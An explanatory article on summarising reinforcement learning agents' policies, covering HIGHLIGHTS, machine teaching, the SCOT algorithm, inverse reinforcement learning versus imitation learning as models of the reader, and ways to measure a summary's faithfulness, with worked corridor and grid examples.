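# Policy summarisation for reinforcement learning agents: reproducing behaviour by imitation and by inverse reinforcement learning

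## What is a policy summary, and how is its faithfulness measured?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a policy by trial and error. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state of its world. It is often a neural network, which people cannot read as a list of rules, and there are usually far too many states to check one at a time. A policy summary is a small set of the agent's decisions from which a person should be able to work out how the agent acts in other states. Researchers test the summary's faithfulness by rebuilding a full policy from it and comparing the result with the original.

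### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered from left to right. Cell 1 is a stairwell, and cell 5 holds a charging dock. Each cell is a *state*, and in each state the robot has two *actions*, left and right. Going right in cell 6 leaves the robot where it is, because there is a wall. After every action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate outcome. The reward is 10 for reaching the dock, −100 for falling down the stairs, and 0 for anything else. Reaching the dock or falling down the stairs ends the episode. The states, actions and rewards, together with the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, form a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives this as the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem.

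The robot's policy is to go right in cells 2, 3 and 4 and left in cell 6. Its *return* from a cell is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Here each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9, so the return is 10 from cell 4, 9 from cell 3 and 8.1 from cell 2.

A *Q-value*, written Q(s, a), is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the robot goes left in cell 4, it lands in cell 3 and has to come back, so its expected return is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 10. A wrong move in cell 2 is far worse.

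| Cell | Robot's action | Q-value of that action | Q-value of the other action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 8.1 | −100 | 108.1 |
| 3 | right | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| 4 | right | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | left | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Suppose someone sees only two of the robot's decisions, moving right in cell 2 and in cell 4, and has to predict what it does in cell 6.

One way to answer is by *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which means inferring the agent's reward from its behaviour and then planning with that reward to predict what it does next. A reader who notices the dock may conclude that the robot is trying to reach it, and will correctly predict left in cell 6. This planning requires some knowledge of how actions change the state. It also requires the right reward, which the two decisions do not determine, because a reward for reaching the far wall would explain them equally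 well.

The other way is *imitation learning* (IL), which predicts an action directly from the actions seen in similar states, without using a reward or a goal. The nearest example to cell 6 is cell 4, where the robot went right, so this reader wrongly predicts that it will go right again. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Know Thy Student* (2022), for example, counts IRL as one branch of imitation learning and calls direct copying "behavioral cloning". Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, use the term only for direct copying. Work on policy summaries needs this narrower sense because it contrasts IL with IRL.

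### Why anyone would want a summary

*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) presented summarising an agent's behaviour as a separate research problem. Such summaries could help people who work alongside an agent, such as a surgeon with a surgical robot, work better with it by anticipating its actions. They could also help people choose among several agents and decide how much autonomy to give an agent they deploy.

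In each case the person needs the information before the agent acts. A summary therefore differs from most explanations of AI systems, which account for a single decision after it is made. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), a longer version of the proposal, illustrates the difference with a medical agent. A local explanation gives the agent's reasons for prescribing one drug to one patient, while a summary shows a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each. The paper also distinguishes summaries from surrogate models, which are simpler models, such as decision trees, that researchers train to behave like the agent. A summary instead shows the agent's behaviour and leaves the reader to work out the decision rule.

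The 2018 proposal had little evidence beyond preliminary work, but it split policy summarisation into three tasks that others could take up: choosing states, describing them in terms a person understands, and building an interface through which the person can ask for more. Researchers have since taken two approaches to choosing states. One ranks states by some measure of interest, and the other starts from a model of the reader.

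### Showing the states that matter most

The ranking approach needs a score. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state s as the gap between the best and the worst Q-value available there:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The last column of the table lists these figures for the corridor, where cell 2 has by far the highest. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation, scores each state as it comes up and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It stores each with the states around it, because a single state conveys little. In the experiments, a summary consisted of five clips of 40 consecutive states each, taken from 50 simulated games. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, adds diversity by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replacing that one if the new state scores higher. This keeps the summary from filling up with five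 near-identical escapes.

Amir and Amir tested this on a version of Pac-Man with three agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Forty participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips of the agent's opening moves, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of medium difficulty. In one comparison, the opening moves misled people, who saw the best agent take risks early and concluded that it would soon lose. In a second experiment with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips for every pair. Adding diversity helped on the hardest pair, the two weakest agents, where the odds of a correct choice were 4.2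 times as high as with plain HIGHLIGHTS.

Amir and Amir list several weaknesses of the formula. It depends on how many actions there are, because a terrible action that the agent would never consider still widens the gap. If the corridor robot gets a third action, "switch off for good", with a penalty of 50, the importance of cell 4 jumps from 1.9 to 60, although the choice between left and right hasn't changed. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, which stays at 1.9 in this example. A harder problem is that the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. A badly trained robot that had never encountered the stairs might rate left and right in cell 2 about equally. Its summary would then leave out cell 2, although the owner of such a robot has the most need to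 see it.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses a measure similar to importance. A state is critical if its best Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than some threshold. If only the policy is available, a state is critical if the policy has low entropy there, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a few actions. To avoid repetition, the method clusters the most critical states and shows one from each cluster.

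Their main study used two driving policies with similar crash rates, one crash per 700 timesteps and one per 640. The weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty participants saw either ten critical states per policy, a one-minute drive, or the policy's behaviour in random states. Only those who saw critical states said significantly more often that they would take the wheel from the weaker policy. Their trust ratings leaned the same way, but the difference was not significant.

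In an earlier experiment on such summaries, with 72 participants and the game of Pong, Huang and colleagues planted flaws in sets of critical states. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the paddle making a wrong move. It did not fall significantly when a set lacked a state that it should have contained, though people took control somewhat more often. To notice a missing state, a reader has to generalise from the examples shown to the ones left out, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a better method would reason about how people do this.

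These are small studies in simple games and simulators, and they measure whether people pick the better agent or know when to step in. None of them asked participants to predict the agent's action in a state they had not seen. Later work still uses HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as a baseline. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared it with summaries that a large language model wrote from logs of the agent's behaviour. Participants preferred the written summaries and identified agents from them at least as well.

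Preference alone would have been weak evidence. In the first Pac-Man experiment, people judged the middling pair of agents significantly more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue more generally in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that much of the research in the field involves no tests of explanations on people, and much of the rest relies only on opinions when it could measure what people are able to do.

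### Choosing examples for a known learner

The second approach assumes a model of how the reader generalises and chooses the examples from which that model best reconstructs the policy, rather than states thought to be interesting in themselves. The mathematics comes from *machine teaching*, the study of how to choose training examples that lead a known learner to a given target.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) introduces machine teaching with a learner who has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 from examples labelled "above" or "below". Getting within 0.001 of the threshold takes on the order of 1,000 random examples. A learner who can choose which points to ask about needs around 10, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above. The teacher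 uses examples because the target cannot be given to the learner directly. A policy summary is a case of machine teaching in which the target is the agent's policy and the learner is a person.

Lage and colleagues write the task as follows:

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π∗) over all T ⊆ D with |T| = k

- π∗ is the agent's actual policy, and D is the set of all state-action pairs that demonstrate it.
- T is the summary, a selection of pairs ⟨s₁, a₁⟩, …, ⟨sₖ, aₖ⟩ from D, and k is its size. The limit stands for the reader's time and patience.
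- M is the assumed model of the reader, for instance an IRL or an IL procedure.
- π̂(T, M) is the full policy that M produces when T is all it has to go on.
- ρ is a measure of similarity between that policy and π∗.

The corridor shows how much this can differ from ranking by importance. Let k be 2 and let M copy the action from the nearest cell in the summary. Ranking by importance selects cells 2 and 4, the pair from the start of the example, and M then gets cell 3 right and cell 6 wrong. Searching all pairs for the best reconstruction selects cell 6 with either cell 3 or cell 4. If the summary is "right in cell 4, left in cell 6", M correctly predicts right in both remaining cells. This summary leaves out the stairwell because M gets cell 2 right without seeing it.

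One form of the problem fixes k and maximises similarity. The other fixes how good the result must be and minimises the number of examples. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the second form for learners who use IRL. It judges the learner by the policy that is optimal under the recovered reward, and does not require the reward itself to match. This is sensible because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, the corridor robot would act the same if the dock were worth 20.

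Everything here depends on M, as an example from Zhu and colleagues shows. A teacher wants to convey a straight line through the origin by showing one point on it. A learner using ordinary least squares, which fits the data as closely as possible, recovers the line exactly, but one using ridge regression, which deliberately shrinks its estimate towards zero, does not. If the true slope is 2 and the teacher shows (1, 2), a ridge learner with a penalty weight of 1 estimates a slope of 1. To teach that learner the true slope, the teacher has to show (1, 4), a point off the line that would lead the least-squares learner to estimate a slope of 4.

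The maker of a policy summary does not have that remedy, because the summary has to show what the agent really does. The maker can only choose which states to include, so a bad guess about the reader does more harm. The *extraction model* is the assumption used to choose the examples, and the *reconstruction model* is whatever turns the summary back into a policy, whether an algorithm or a person's own reasoning. The two are matched if they are the same and mismatched otherwise. Amir and colleagues call it a key challenge that nobody knows in advance how people will generalise, and in 2019 Lage and colleagues set out to measure how much harm a mismatch does.

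### Two measures of faithfulness

The objective does not specify ρ, and Lage and colleagues report two measures of reconstruction quality. *Reconstruction accuracy* is the share of states outside the summary in which the reconstructed policy chooses the same action as the agent. *Value difference* is the absolute difference in return between the agent's policy and the reconstructed one. They report both because their IL summaries optimise reconstruction accuracy, while their IRL summaries indirectly optimise value difference.

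The two can differ greatly. Suppose a hundred states lie outside the summary, and each episode starts in one of them with equal probability and ends after one action. In 99 of these states, the agent's action earns 10 and the alternative earns 9. In the last one, at the top of some stairs, the agent's action earns 10 and the alternative earns −100.

| | Wrong in 20 ordinary states | Wrong only at the stairs |
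|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction accuracy | 80% | 99% |
| Average return (agent: 10) | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Value difference | 0.2 | 1.1 |

By accuracy the second reconstruction is nearly perfect. By value it is more than five times as bad as the first.

In longer episodes, a reader with the wrong rule for a state repeats the error every time the state comes up. In the corridor example, consider a reconstruction that is wrong only in cell 4, where it goes left. Once it reaches cell 4, it moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 and never docks. Averaged over starts in cells 2, 3, 4 and 6, the return falls from about 9.3 to 2.5, a value difference of 6.8. A single error in cell 6 lowers the same average by 2.5, and one in cell 2 lowers it by 27, although all three reconstructions agree with the robot in three cells out of four. The Q-value gap in cell 4 was only 1.9, because a Q-value measures the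 effect of one wrong action after which the agent resumes its usual policy. Importance can therefore understate how much a reader's misunderstanding of a state would reduce the return.

Accuracy can also be low when the value difference is zero, because several actions may be equally good. An open grid often has several equally short routes to a goal, so a reconstruction that goes up and then right where the agent goes right and then up loses accuracy at every step without losing any value. Lage and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in the grid part of their study with human participants by testing only states with a single best action.

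Both figures also depend on which states are evaluated. In their grid world and small Pac-Man maze, Lage and colleagues computed accuracy over every state outside the summary and value over ten-step runs from every possible start. In a simulator of HIV treatment, where an agent decides whether to give each of two drugs, they used the states that came up in five episodes of 200 steps, so mistakes about patients who never appear in those episodes are not counted. They also rescaled value differences to run from 0 to 1, since the raw numbers mean little to a reader. The scaled figures can rank methods within a domain, but they do not measure how much harm a given reconstruction would do.

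Accuracy is the only practical measure when the summary's readers are human. An experimenter can ask a person what the agent would do in a few dozen states, but measuring the value difference would require a prediction for every state the agent might reach. As a compromise, Amir and colleagues suggest scoring people's predictions separately on important states or on common ones. A separate score for important states would reveal an error at the top of the stairs even if the other 99 answers were correct.

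## How does inverse reinforcement learning choose which behaviour to show?

As the corridor robot showed, more than one reward can explain the same decisions. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace back to Stuart Russell (1998) the point that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour does not determine its reward. Since the reader only has to predict actions, the maker of an IRL-based summary works out which rewards would lead to wrong predictions and chooses decisions that rule them out.

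### What one decision reveals about the reward

The methods in this section assume that the reward is *linear in features*. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if a cell is grey and 0 otherwise. The reward of a state s is a weighted sum of its features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The reader knows the features and has to infer the weights.

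Returns are then linear too. The *expected feature counts* μ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The Q-value is the weighted sum of these totals, Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a).

Suppose the agent takes action a where it could have taken b. If it acts optimally, Q(s, a) is at least as high as Q(s, b), which means that

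w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

The feature counts follow from the policy and the environment's dynamics, so only the weights are unknown. The weights that satisfy the inequality form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each alternative action the agent rejected adds another half-space, and the true weights must lie in all of them.

Applying the inequality to every state and every alternative gives the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, the set of all reward functions under which the policy is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived this description in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A summary includes only the inequalities for the states it contains, so it usually also allows rewards outside the class, and those are the rewards that can mislead a reader.

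### Six cells and a detour

The following grid is a simplified version of an example from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum, 2018).

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | exit | grey | white |
| **Bottom** | white | white | white |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it bumps into the edge. It collects the reward of its current cell at every step, including the first. The exit gives no reward and ends the episode, and rewards are not discounted. The reward function has two weights, one for white cells and one for grey.

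From the top right, the agent goes down, left, left and up to get round the grey cell. It passes through four white cells and no grey ones, so its feature counts are (4, 0), with white listed first. Going straight left would have taken it through one white cell and one grey, with counts of (1, 1). The difference is (3, −1), so the inequality becomes 3 × white − grey ≥ 0, or grey ≤ 3 × white. The agent could also have bumped into the wall before setting off, which would have raised the white count to five. It did not, so white ≤ 0.

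The same calculation for each of the other cells gives:

| Cell | Agent's move | What the move implies |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | down | white ≤ 0 and grey ≤ 3 × white |
| Bottom right | left | white ≤ 0 |
| Bottom middle | left | white ≤ 0 and grey ≤ white |
| Bottom left | up | white ≤ 0 |
| Grey cell | left | white ≤ 0 and grey ≤ 0 |

The rest of the table follows from the top row, so white ≤ 0 and grey ≤ 3 × white define the whole behavioural equivalence class. Brown and Niekum use a discount factor of 0.9, which gives the later steps of the detour less weight, and their limit on grey is 2.539 × white.

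A path from the top right shows both inequalities. A path from the bottom right shows only white ≤ 0 and grey ≤ white. A reader who sees only the second path may settle on −1 for white and −1.5 for grey, which explain every move in it. With these weights, the direct route from the top right returns −2.5 and the detour −4, so the reader predicts that the agent will cross the grey cell. If the agent's real weights are −1 and −5, crossing returns −6 and the detour −4, so the agent takes the detour. The reader is wrong about one of the two cells outside the summary, which gives a reconstruction accuracy of 50%. The value difference, averaged over all five starting cells, is 0.4.

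Ranking states by importance would not have prevented this. With weights of −1 and −5, the gap between the best and worst Q-value is 5 in the grey cell, 4 in the bottom middle and 2 in each of the others, so the two most important states are the grey cell and the bottom middle. Showing them does not rule out the same false reward. A single decision, going down from the top right, is enough to establish the whole class. The importance score is high where some action would be very bad, but a decision reveals more about the weights where the agent had a reasonable alternative, because rejecting it shows how heavily the agent's reward penalises the grey cell.

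The theory has a small gap at the edge of the class. Brown and Niekum claim that any reward in the class leads the learner to the teacher's return unless the reward is the same in every state. A reward of 0 for white and −1 for grey satisfies both inequalities and differs between states, but it makes bumping into a wall for ever as good as walking to the exit, so the learner may not achieve the teacher's return. The claim holds for rewards in the interior of the class, where the agent's action is strictly better than any alternative that leads to different feature counts.

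### Choosing demonstrations by volume

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first algorithm to choose demonstrations for an IRL learner. The algorithm estimates how much of the space of possible weights a set of demonstrations leaves open. It limits each weight to a fixed range, draws random points from those ranges and calculates the share that satisfy all the inequalities so far. It then adds the demonstration that reduces this share the most, and repeats until the share falls below a threshold.

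In the six-cell grid, both weights lie between −1 and 1, so the possible weights form a square. The path from the bottom right is consistent with 1/8 of that square, and the path from the top right with 1/24. The volume method correctly picks the path from the top right.

Cakmak and Lopes tested the method on four navigation tasks using two small maps. Learners given demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations as learners taught with the method to reach similar performance in two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two. The method tended to choose starting points where two routes were almost equally good.

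To test whether advice based on this pattern helps people teach, an experiment asked 80 participants to choose where a simulated robot's demonstrations should start. Half of them read that a path is more informative if other paths from nearby are also good options. Of the 40 who read this advice, 17 chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 5 of the 40 who did not. With ten people per task in each group, the improvement in the robot's knowledge of the reward was statistically significant in only one of the four tasks. Still, because so few people succeeded without advice, the results suggest that a developer who picks examples by hand would often pick uninformative ones.

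Brown and Niekum explain that the volume method can stop too early, because a small volume does not guarantee correct behaviour. With a threshold of 0.15 in the six-cell grid, the algorithm would accept the path from the bottom right, even though the remaining 1/8 of the square includes rewards that send the agent across the grey cell. The right threshold varies by problem, and the algorithm never finishes if the threshold is set too low.

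Ties cause a more serious failure. If two actions are equally good in some state and the summary shows both, the first implies that one Q-value is at least as high as the other, and the second implies the reverse. The two Q-values must then be equal, which confines the weights to a flat slice of the space. Because this slice has no volume, the algorithm computes the remaining uncertainty as zero, even if the grid contains a third colour that no demonstration has covered.

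Sampling is also unreliable when there are many features. Knowing only the signs of eight weights reduces the region to 1/256 of the box, and further inequalities soon make it so thin that no random point lands in it. The estimate then drops to zero even though many rewards are still possible. Brown and Niekum saw this in 6x6 grids with ten or more features, where the volume method consistently chose too few demonstrations even after they had removed the problem of ties.

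### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does not measure volume. It lists the inequalities that define the behavioural equivalence class and looks for a small set of demonstrations that includes them all. This is an instance of *set cover*, a standard problem in computer science in which one has to cover a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. SCOT has five steps:

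1. Find the optimal policy for the agent's reward, and compute the expected feature counts of every action in every state.
2. Write down the inequality for each state and each alternative action. Together they define the class.
3. Remove redundant inequalities. For each one, the algorithm uses linear programming to check whether the others already imply it, and drops it if they do.
4. Run the policy from each possible starting state to get candidate demonstrations, and note which of the remaining inequalities each candidate shows.
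5. Pick the candidate that shows the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

In the six-cell grid, step 3 reduces the list to white ≤ 0 and grey ≤ 3 × white. The candidate from the top right covers both, so SCOT picks it and stops. If each demonstration may contain only one decision, SCOT picks "down in the top right".

SCOT needs much less computation than a direct search, which would have to solve an IRL problem for every possible set of demonstrations. It solves one planning problem to get the policy and one system of equations to get the feature counts, and the remaining steps are routine.

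Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9x9 grids with eight cell types, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. For each set of pairs, an IRL learner inferred the most likely reward and planned with it. They then counted the states in which the learner's action was not optimal under the true reward. The number in brackets is how many random points the volume method used.

| Method | Pairs shown | Wrong actions | Loss of return | Time (seconds) |
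|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (100,000) | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 |
| Volume (1,000,000) | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1.076 | 1,621 |
| Volume (10,000,000) | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |

SCOT reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly in about a second, while the best run of the volume method took nearly three hours and got 18.6% of the actions wrong. Leaving out step 3 made the summaries almost four times as long without a noticeable gain.

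The random pairs in the last row did better than the volume method because there were about twice as many of them. Much of SCOT's lead over the volume method therefore comes from showing enough examples. Compared with a random set of the same size, SCOT's selection reduced the share of wrong actions from 10.1% to 0.7%, though the loss in return was small for both.

The reduction to set cover also works without IRL. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) applies it to a learner that copies actions by giving each one a score that is linear in its features. Each demonstration still excludes half-spaces of weights, but the inequality compares the features of the two actions themselves rather than everything that follows from them, as it does for an IRL learner.

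### How close does SCOT come to the smallest set?

Step 5 greedily takes the best next candidate without looking ahead, so SCOT may use more demonstrations than necessary. Brown and Niekum describe it as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, this cannot be literally true, because no complete set is smaller than the minimum. If it instead means that SCOT uses at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6, times the minimum, the claim is stronger than theory supports.

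In a related problem, the number of demonstrations is fixed and the aim is to cover as many inequalities as possible. The greedy choice then covers at least 63% as many as the best set of that size. If the aim is to cover all n inequalities with as few demonstrations as possible, the usual guarantee is that the greedy choice needs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times the minimum. This factor grows roughly like the natural logarithm of n and is 3.6 for 20 inequalities.

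A simple example breaks the 1.6 limit. Suppose there are 30 inequalities, and two demonstrations cover separate halves of 15 each. A third demonstration covers 8 from each half, 16 in all, so the greedy algorithm picks it first. If three more demonstrations cover 8, 4 and 2 of the remaining inequalities, again split evenly between the halves, the algorithm picks those too and ends up with four demonstrations instead of two. Nothing suggests that grid worlds often produce such patterns, and SCOT's summaries may well be close to minimal in practice, but the proof does not show that they are.

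Cakmak and Lopes state the same ratio for the volume method, but there it can only apply to the volume that a given number of demonstrations rules out, so it gives no limit on how many demonstrations the method needs either.

Policy summaries usually have a fixed size, so Lage and colleagues adapted SCOT to stop at a set budget, or to add random trajectories if it covers every inequality before then. The 63% guarantee does apply to this version, but it counts inequalities, and some are more useful than others. In the six-cell grid, white ≤ 0 and grey ≤ 3 × white each count as one, although the first affects the agent's behaviour everywhere and the second only in the top right. SCOT works towards complete coverage and cannot identify which of two incomplete summaries would mislead a reader less.

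### Which learners the theory covers

A complete set of inequalities helps a learner only if the learner infers the same inequalities from the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum prove that Bayesian IRL, policy matching and maximum-likelihood IRL all do so when the demonstrations contain no errors. Bayesian IRL, for instance, assigns each possible reward a probability. It assumes that the agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where α represents the learner's confidence that the agent acts optimally. As α approaches infinity, any reward under which the demonstrated action is not among the best gets a probability of zero, which is the same as enforcing the inequality.

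Such learners treat the examples as ordinary samples of behaviour, but a learner can infer more by taking into account that a teacher picked them. Brown and Niekum built a learner that does this by adding a term to Bayesian IRL. For each possible reward, it runs SCOT to find the demonstrations a good teacher would have given, and lowers the reward's probability if the actual demonstrations are much more or less informative.

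One example is a row of orange, white and black cells with a single short demonstration. Several policies fit the demonstration, and standard Bayesian IRL treats them as equally likely. The modified learner infers that the agent likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. It rules out a constant preference for black because a good teacher would have shown that by starting at the far left and walking all the way to the right. The modified learner also needed fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian IRL in a simulated task of sorting balls into bins. Readers of a policy summary usually know that someone chose its contents, but SCOT does not use this knowledge.

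### Maximum-entropy IRL as the reconstruction step

SCOT chooses the demonstrations, and a separate algorithm turns them back into a policy. For this, Lage and colleagues use *maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It finds weights under which the expected feature counts match those in the demonstrations. Many patterns of behaviour can have the same feature counts, so the method picks the most random one to avoid assuming preferences that the demonstrations do not show. In a world without chance events, each path then has a probability proportional to exp(its return), so better paths are more likely but worse ones remain possible.

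The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and computes how likely each path is under them. It compares the resulting feature counts with the demonstrated ones, shifts the weights in the direction of the difference, and repeats. Lage and colleagues allowed up to 100 rounds and stopped earlier if the weights hardly changed. Planning with the final weights gives the reconstructed policy.

The six-cell grid shows how this relates to the half-spaces. Suppose the demonstration is the detour from the top right, with feature counts of (4, 0). The shift in each round is found by subtracting each possible path's counts from (4, 0), then averaging the differences, weighted by how likely each path is. The direct route through the grey cell gives a difference of (3, −1), and a detour with one bump into the wall gives (−1, 0). These are the vectors that defined grey ≤ 3 × white and white ≤ 0. Each round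 therefore pushes the weights towards satisfying the inequalities, and the alternatives that are most likely under the current weights have the most influence.

Maximum-entropy IRL, by contrast, has no sharp boundary. If grey equals 3 × white, the detour and the direct route have the same return, and the inequality holds. Maximum-entropy IRL then assigns the two routes equal probability. Since the agent took the detour, the algorithm keeps lowering grey relative to white. This tends to move the weights away from the edge of the class, where ties could cause wrong predictions.

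The IRL summary and IRL reconstruction that Lage and colleagues describe as matched use similar but not identical models of the learner. SCOT chooses the summary for a learner that applies exact inequalities. The reconstruction uses maximum-entropy IRL, which weighs probabilities, may stop before converging, and is not one of the three learners in Brown and Niekum's proof. A matched reconstruction can therefore fall short even when the examples are well chosen.

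Ziebart's version of the calculation attributes the randomness to an agent that sometimes acts imperfectly, but Lage and colleagues note that the same formula also describes a reader who infers the reward inexactly.

### What the method needs

The summary's maker needs to know the dynamics (how actions change the state) to compute feature counts, and the reader needs to know them to plan. A reader who doesn't know what "down" does in the six-cell grid learns almost nothing from SCOT's one-decision summary, even though in theory it determines the agent's behaviour in every cell.

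Real problems rarely come with a complete table of transitions. The HIV simulator that Lage and colleagues used describes a patient by six continuous measurements. Their IRL model needs an explicit list of states, so they grouped the patients' states into 100 clusters and treated each cluster as one state. This lost little information about the policy, since predicting the most common action in each cluster was right more than 95% of the time. However, their IRL reader plans with coarser states than the agent does. For continuous problems, Brown and Niekum suggest estimating the class from a sample of starting states. SCOT would still finish, but it could only cover the inequalities found in the sample.

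**Suitable features.** The reward must be a weighted sum of features that the reader also uses. Suppose a colour-blind reader sees all five cells of the grid as the same and looks for a single weight per step. The agent took four steps where two would have done, so the weight cannot be negative. It also did not bump into walls to use up time, so the weight cannot be positive. The weight must then be zero, which predicts nothing, so this reader cannot describe the agent's behaviour even though it is sensible.

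Adding more features has a drawback, because the summary must convey each new weight. In Brown and Niekum's tests, SCOT chose more demonstrations as the number of features grew.

The inequalities assume that the agent always takes the best action for some reward. A badly trained agent might avoid the grey cell from the top right, but go up through it on reaching the bottom middle. Its detour then passes through the grey cell and three white cells, two more white cells than the direct route, so white cells cannot have a negative reward. They cannot have a positive reward either, because the agent does not linger on them. The same reasoning applies to the grey cell, so both rewards must be zero, and the agent's behavioural equivalence class contains no useful reward.

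A method that tolerates inconsistent behaviour, such as maximum-entropy IRL, would still infer a reward, but planning with that reward cannot reproduce the inconsistency. The reader would predict either that the agent always avoids the grey cell or that it always takes the shortest way. This is a serious limitation for anyone using a summary to find an agent's faults, because faults are the part of its behaviour that a reward is least likely to explain. In its original form, SCOT starts from a reward and computes the optimal policy itself, without using a trained agent's behaviour.

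The behavioural equivalence class is specific to one environment. In the six-cell grid, reward weights of (−1, −4) and (−1, −10) produce the same behaviour. In a larger grid, where avoiding one grey cell means crossing six extra white ones, an agent with the first weights would cut through the grey cell and an agent with the second would go round it. Someone who sees only a summary from the small grid cannot tell which of these weights the agent has.

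Larian, Lin and colleagues prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) that this is a general problem. Even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if paths in another environment differ in ways that no paths in the first one do. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that observing agents with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. Their result applies to agents that are also rewarded for keeping their actions random.

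Larian and colleagues extend SCOT with an algorithm that first picks a small set of environments that together reveal all the inequalities, and then picks demonstrations or other feedback within them. They tested it on families of 50 small grids with a shared reward. The learner never saw ten of the grids in each family during teaching. On these ten, its policy lost no return in plain grids and almost none in grids with lava. It clearly lost return when the same amount of feedback came from randomly chosen environments. With demonstrations alone, the algorithm used four or five environments on average, so a summary would not need to show many.

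They also compared demonstrations with other ways of conveying a reward. With five pieces of feedback in one grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons between two paths did, because each demonstration implies many inequalities at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down more, because they can also rank two bad paths. Policy summaries are short, so demonstrations seem to be the right format for them.

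All of these tests used simulated learners that apply the inequalities without error, in deterministic grids. Larian and colleagues leave continuous environments and noisy human feedback to future work. Brown and Niekum also left continuous environments to future work in 2018.

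## How does imitation learning choose which behaviour to show?

A reader who copies actions needs no reward and no knowledge of how actions change the state. The agent's behaviour does not have to make sense either. In the six-cell grid, a reader who has seen an inconsistent agent both go round the grey cell and walk through it can expect the same moves again. The reader does need a sense of which states are alike, because that determines where an action seen in one state carries over. The maker of an IL-based summary models this sense of similarity and looks for examples whose actions carry over correctly.

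### Predicting from remembered examples

Lage and colleagues base their model of this reader on exemplar theory, a psychological account of how people categorise things. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, propose that people judge a new item using only particular examples they remember, without a general description of the category. The new item reminds them of similar examples and what they know about them. In a policy summary, the remembered examples are the states shown, and the categories are the agent's actions.

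In Medin and Schaffer's model, the similarities on separate features are multiplied. Suppose a matching feature counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0.2. An example with one mismatch then has a similarity of 0.2, and an example with two has 0.04. A perfect match and an example with two mismatches total 1.04, while two examples with one mismatch each total only 0.4, though both pairs contain two mismatches. Close examples therefore have far more influence on the prediction than distant ones. Medin and Schaffer's four experiments supported this model over one that treats each feature independently.

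A later paper, *Is Generalization General?*, describes experiments with opposite results on how people generalise when they see more examples of a category. Exemplar models predict that people extend the category further. A rival Bayesian theory predicts that they draw its boundary more tightly, because examples from a wider category would probably have been more spread out. If a summary shows ten similar states in which the agent goes left, the two theories can give different predictions about what people will expect the agent to do in a state just outside that range.

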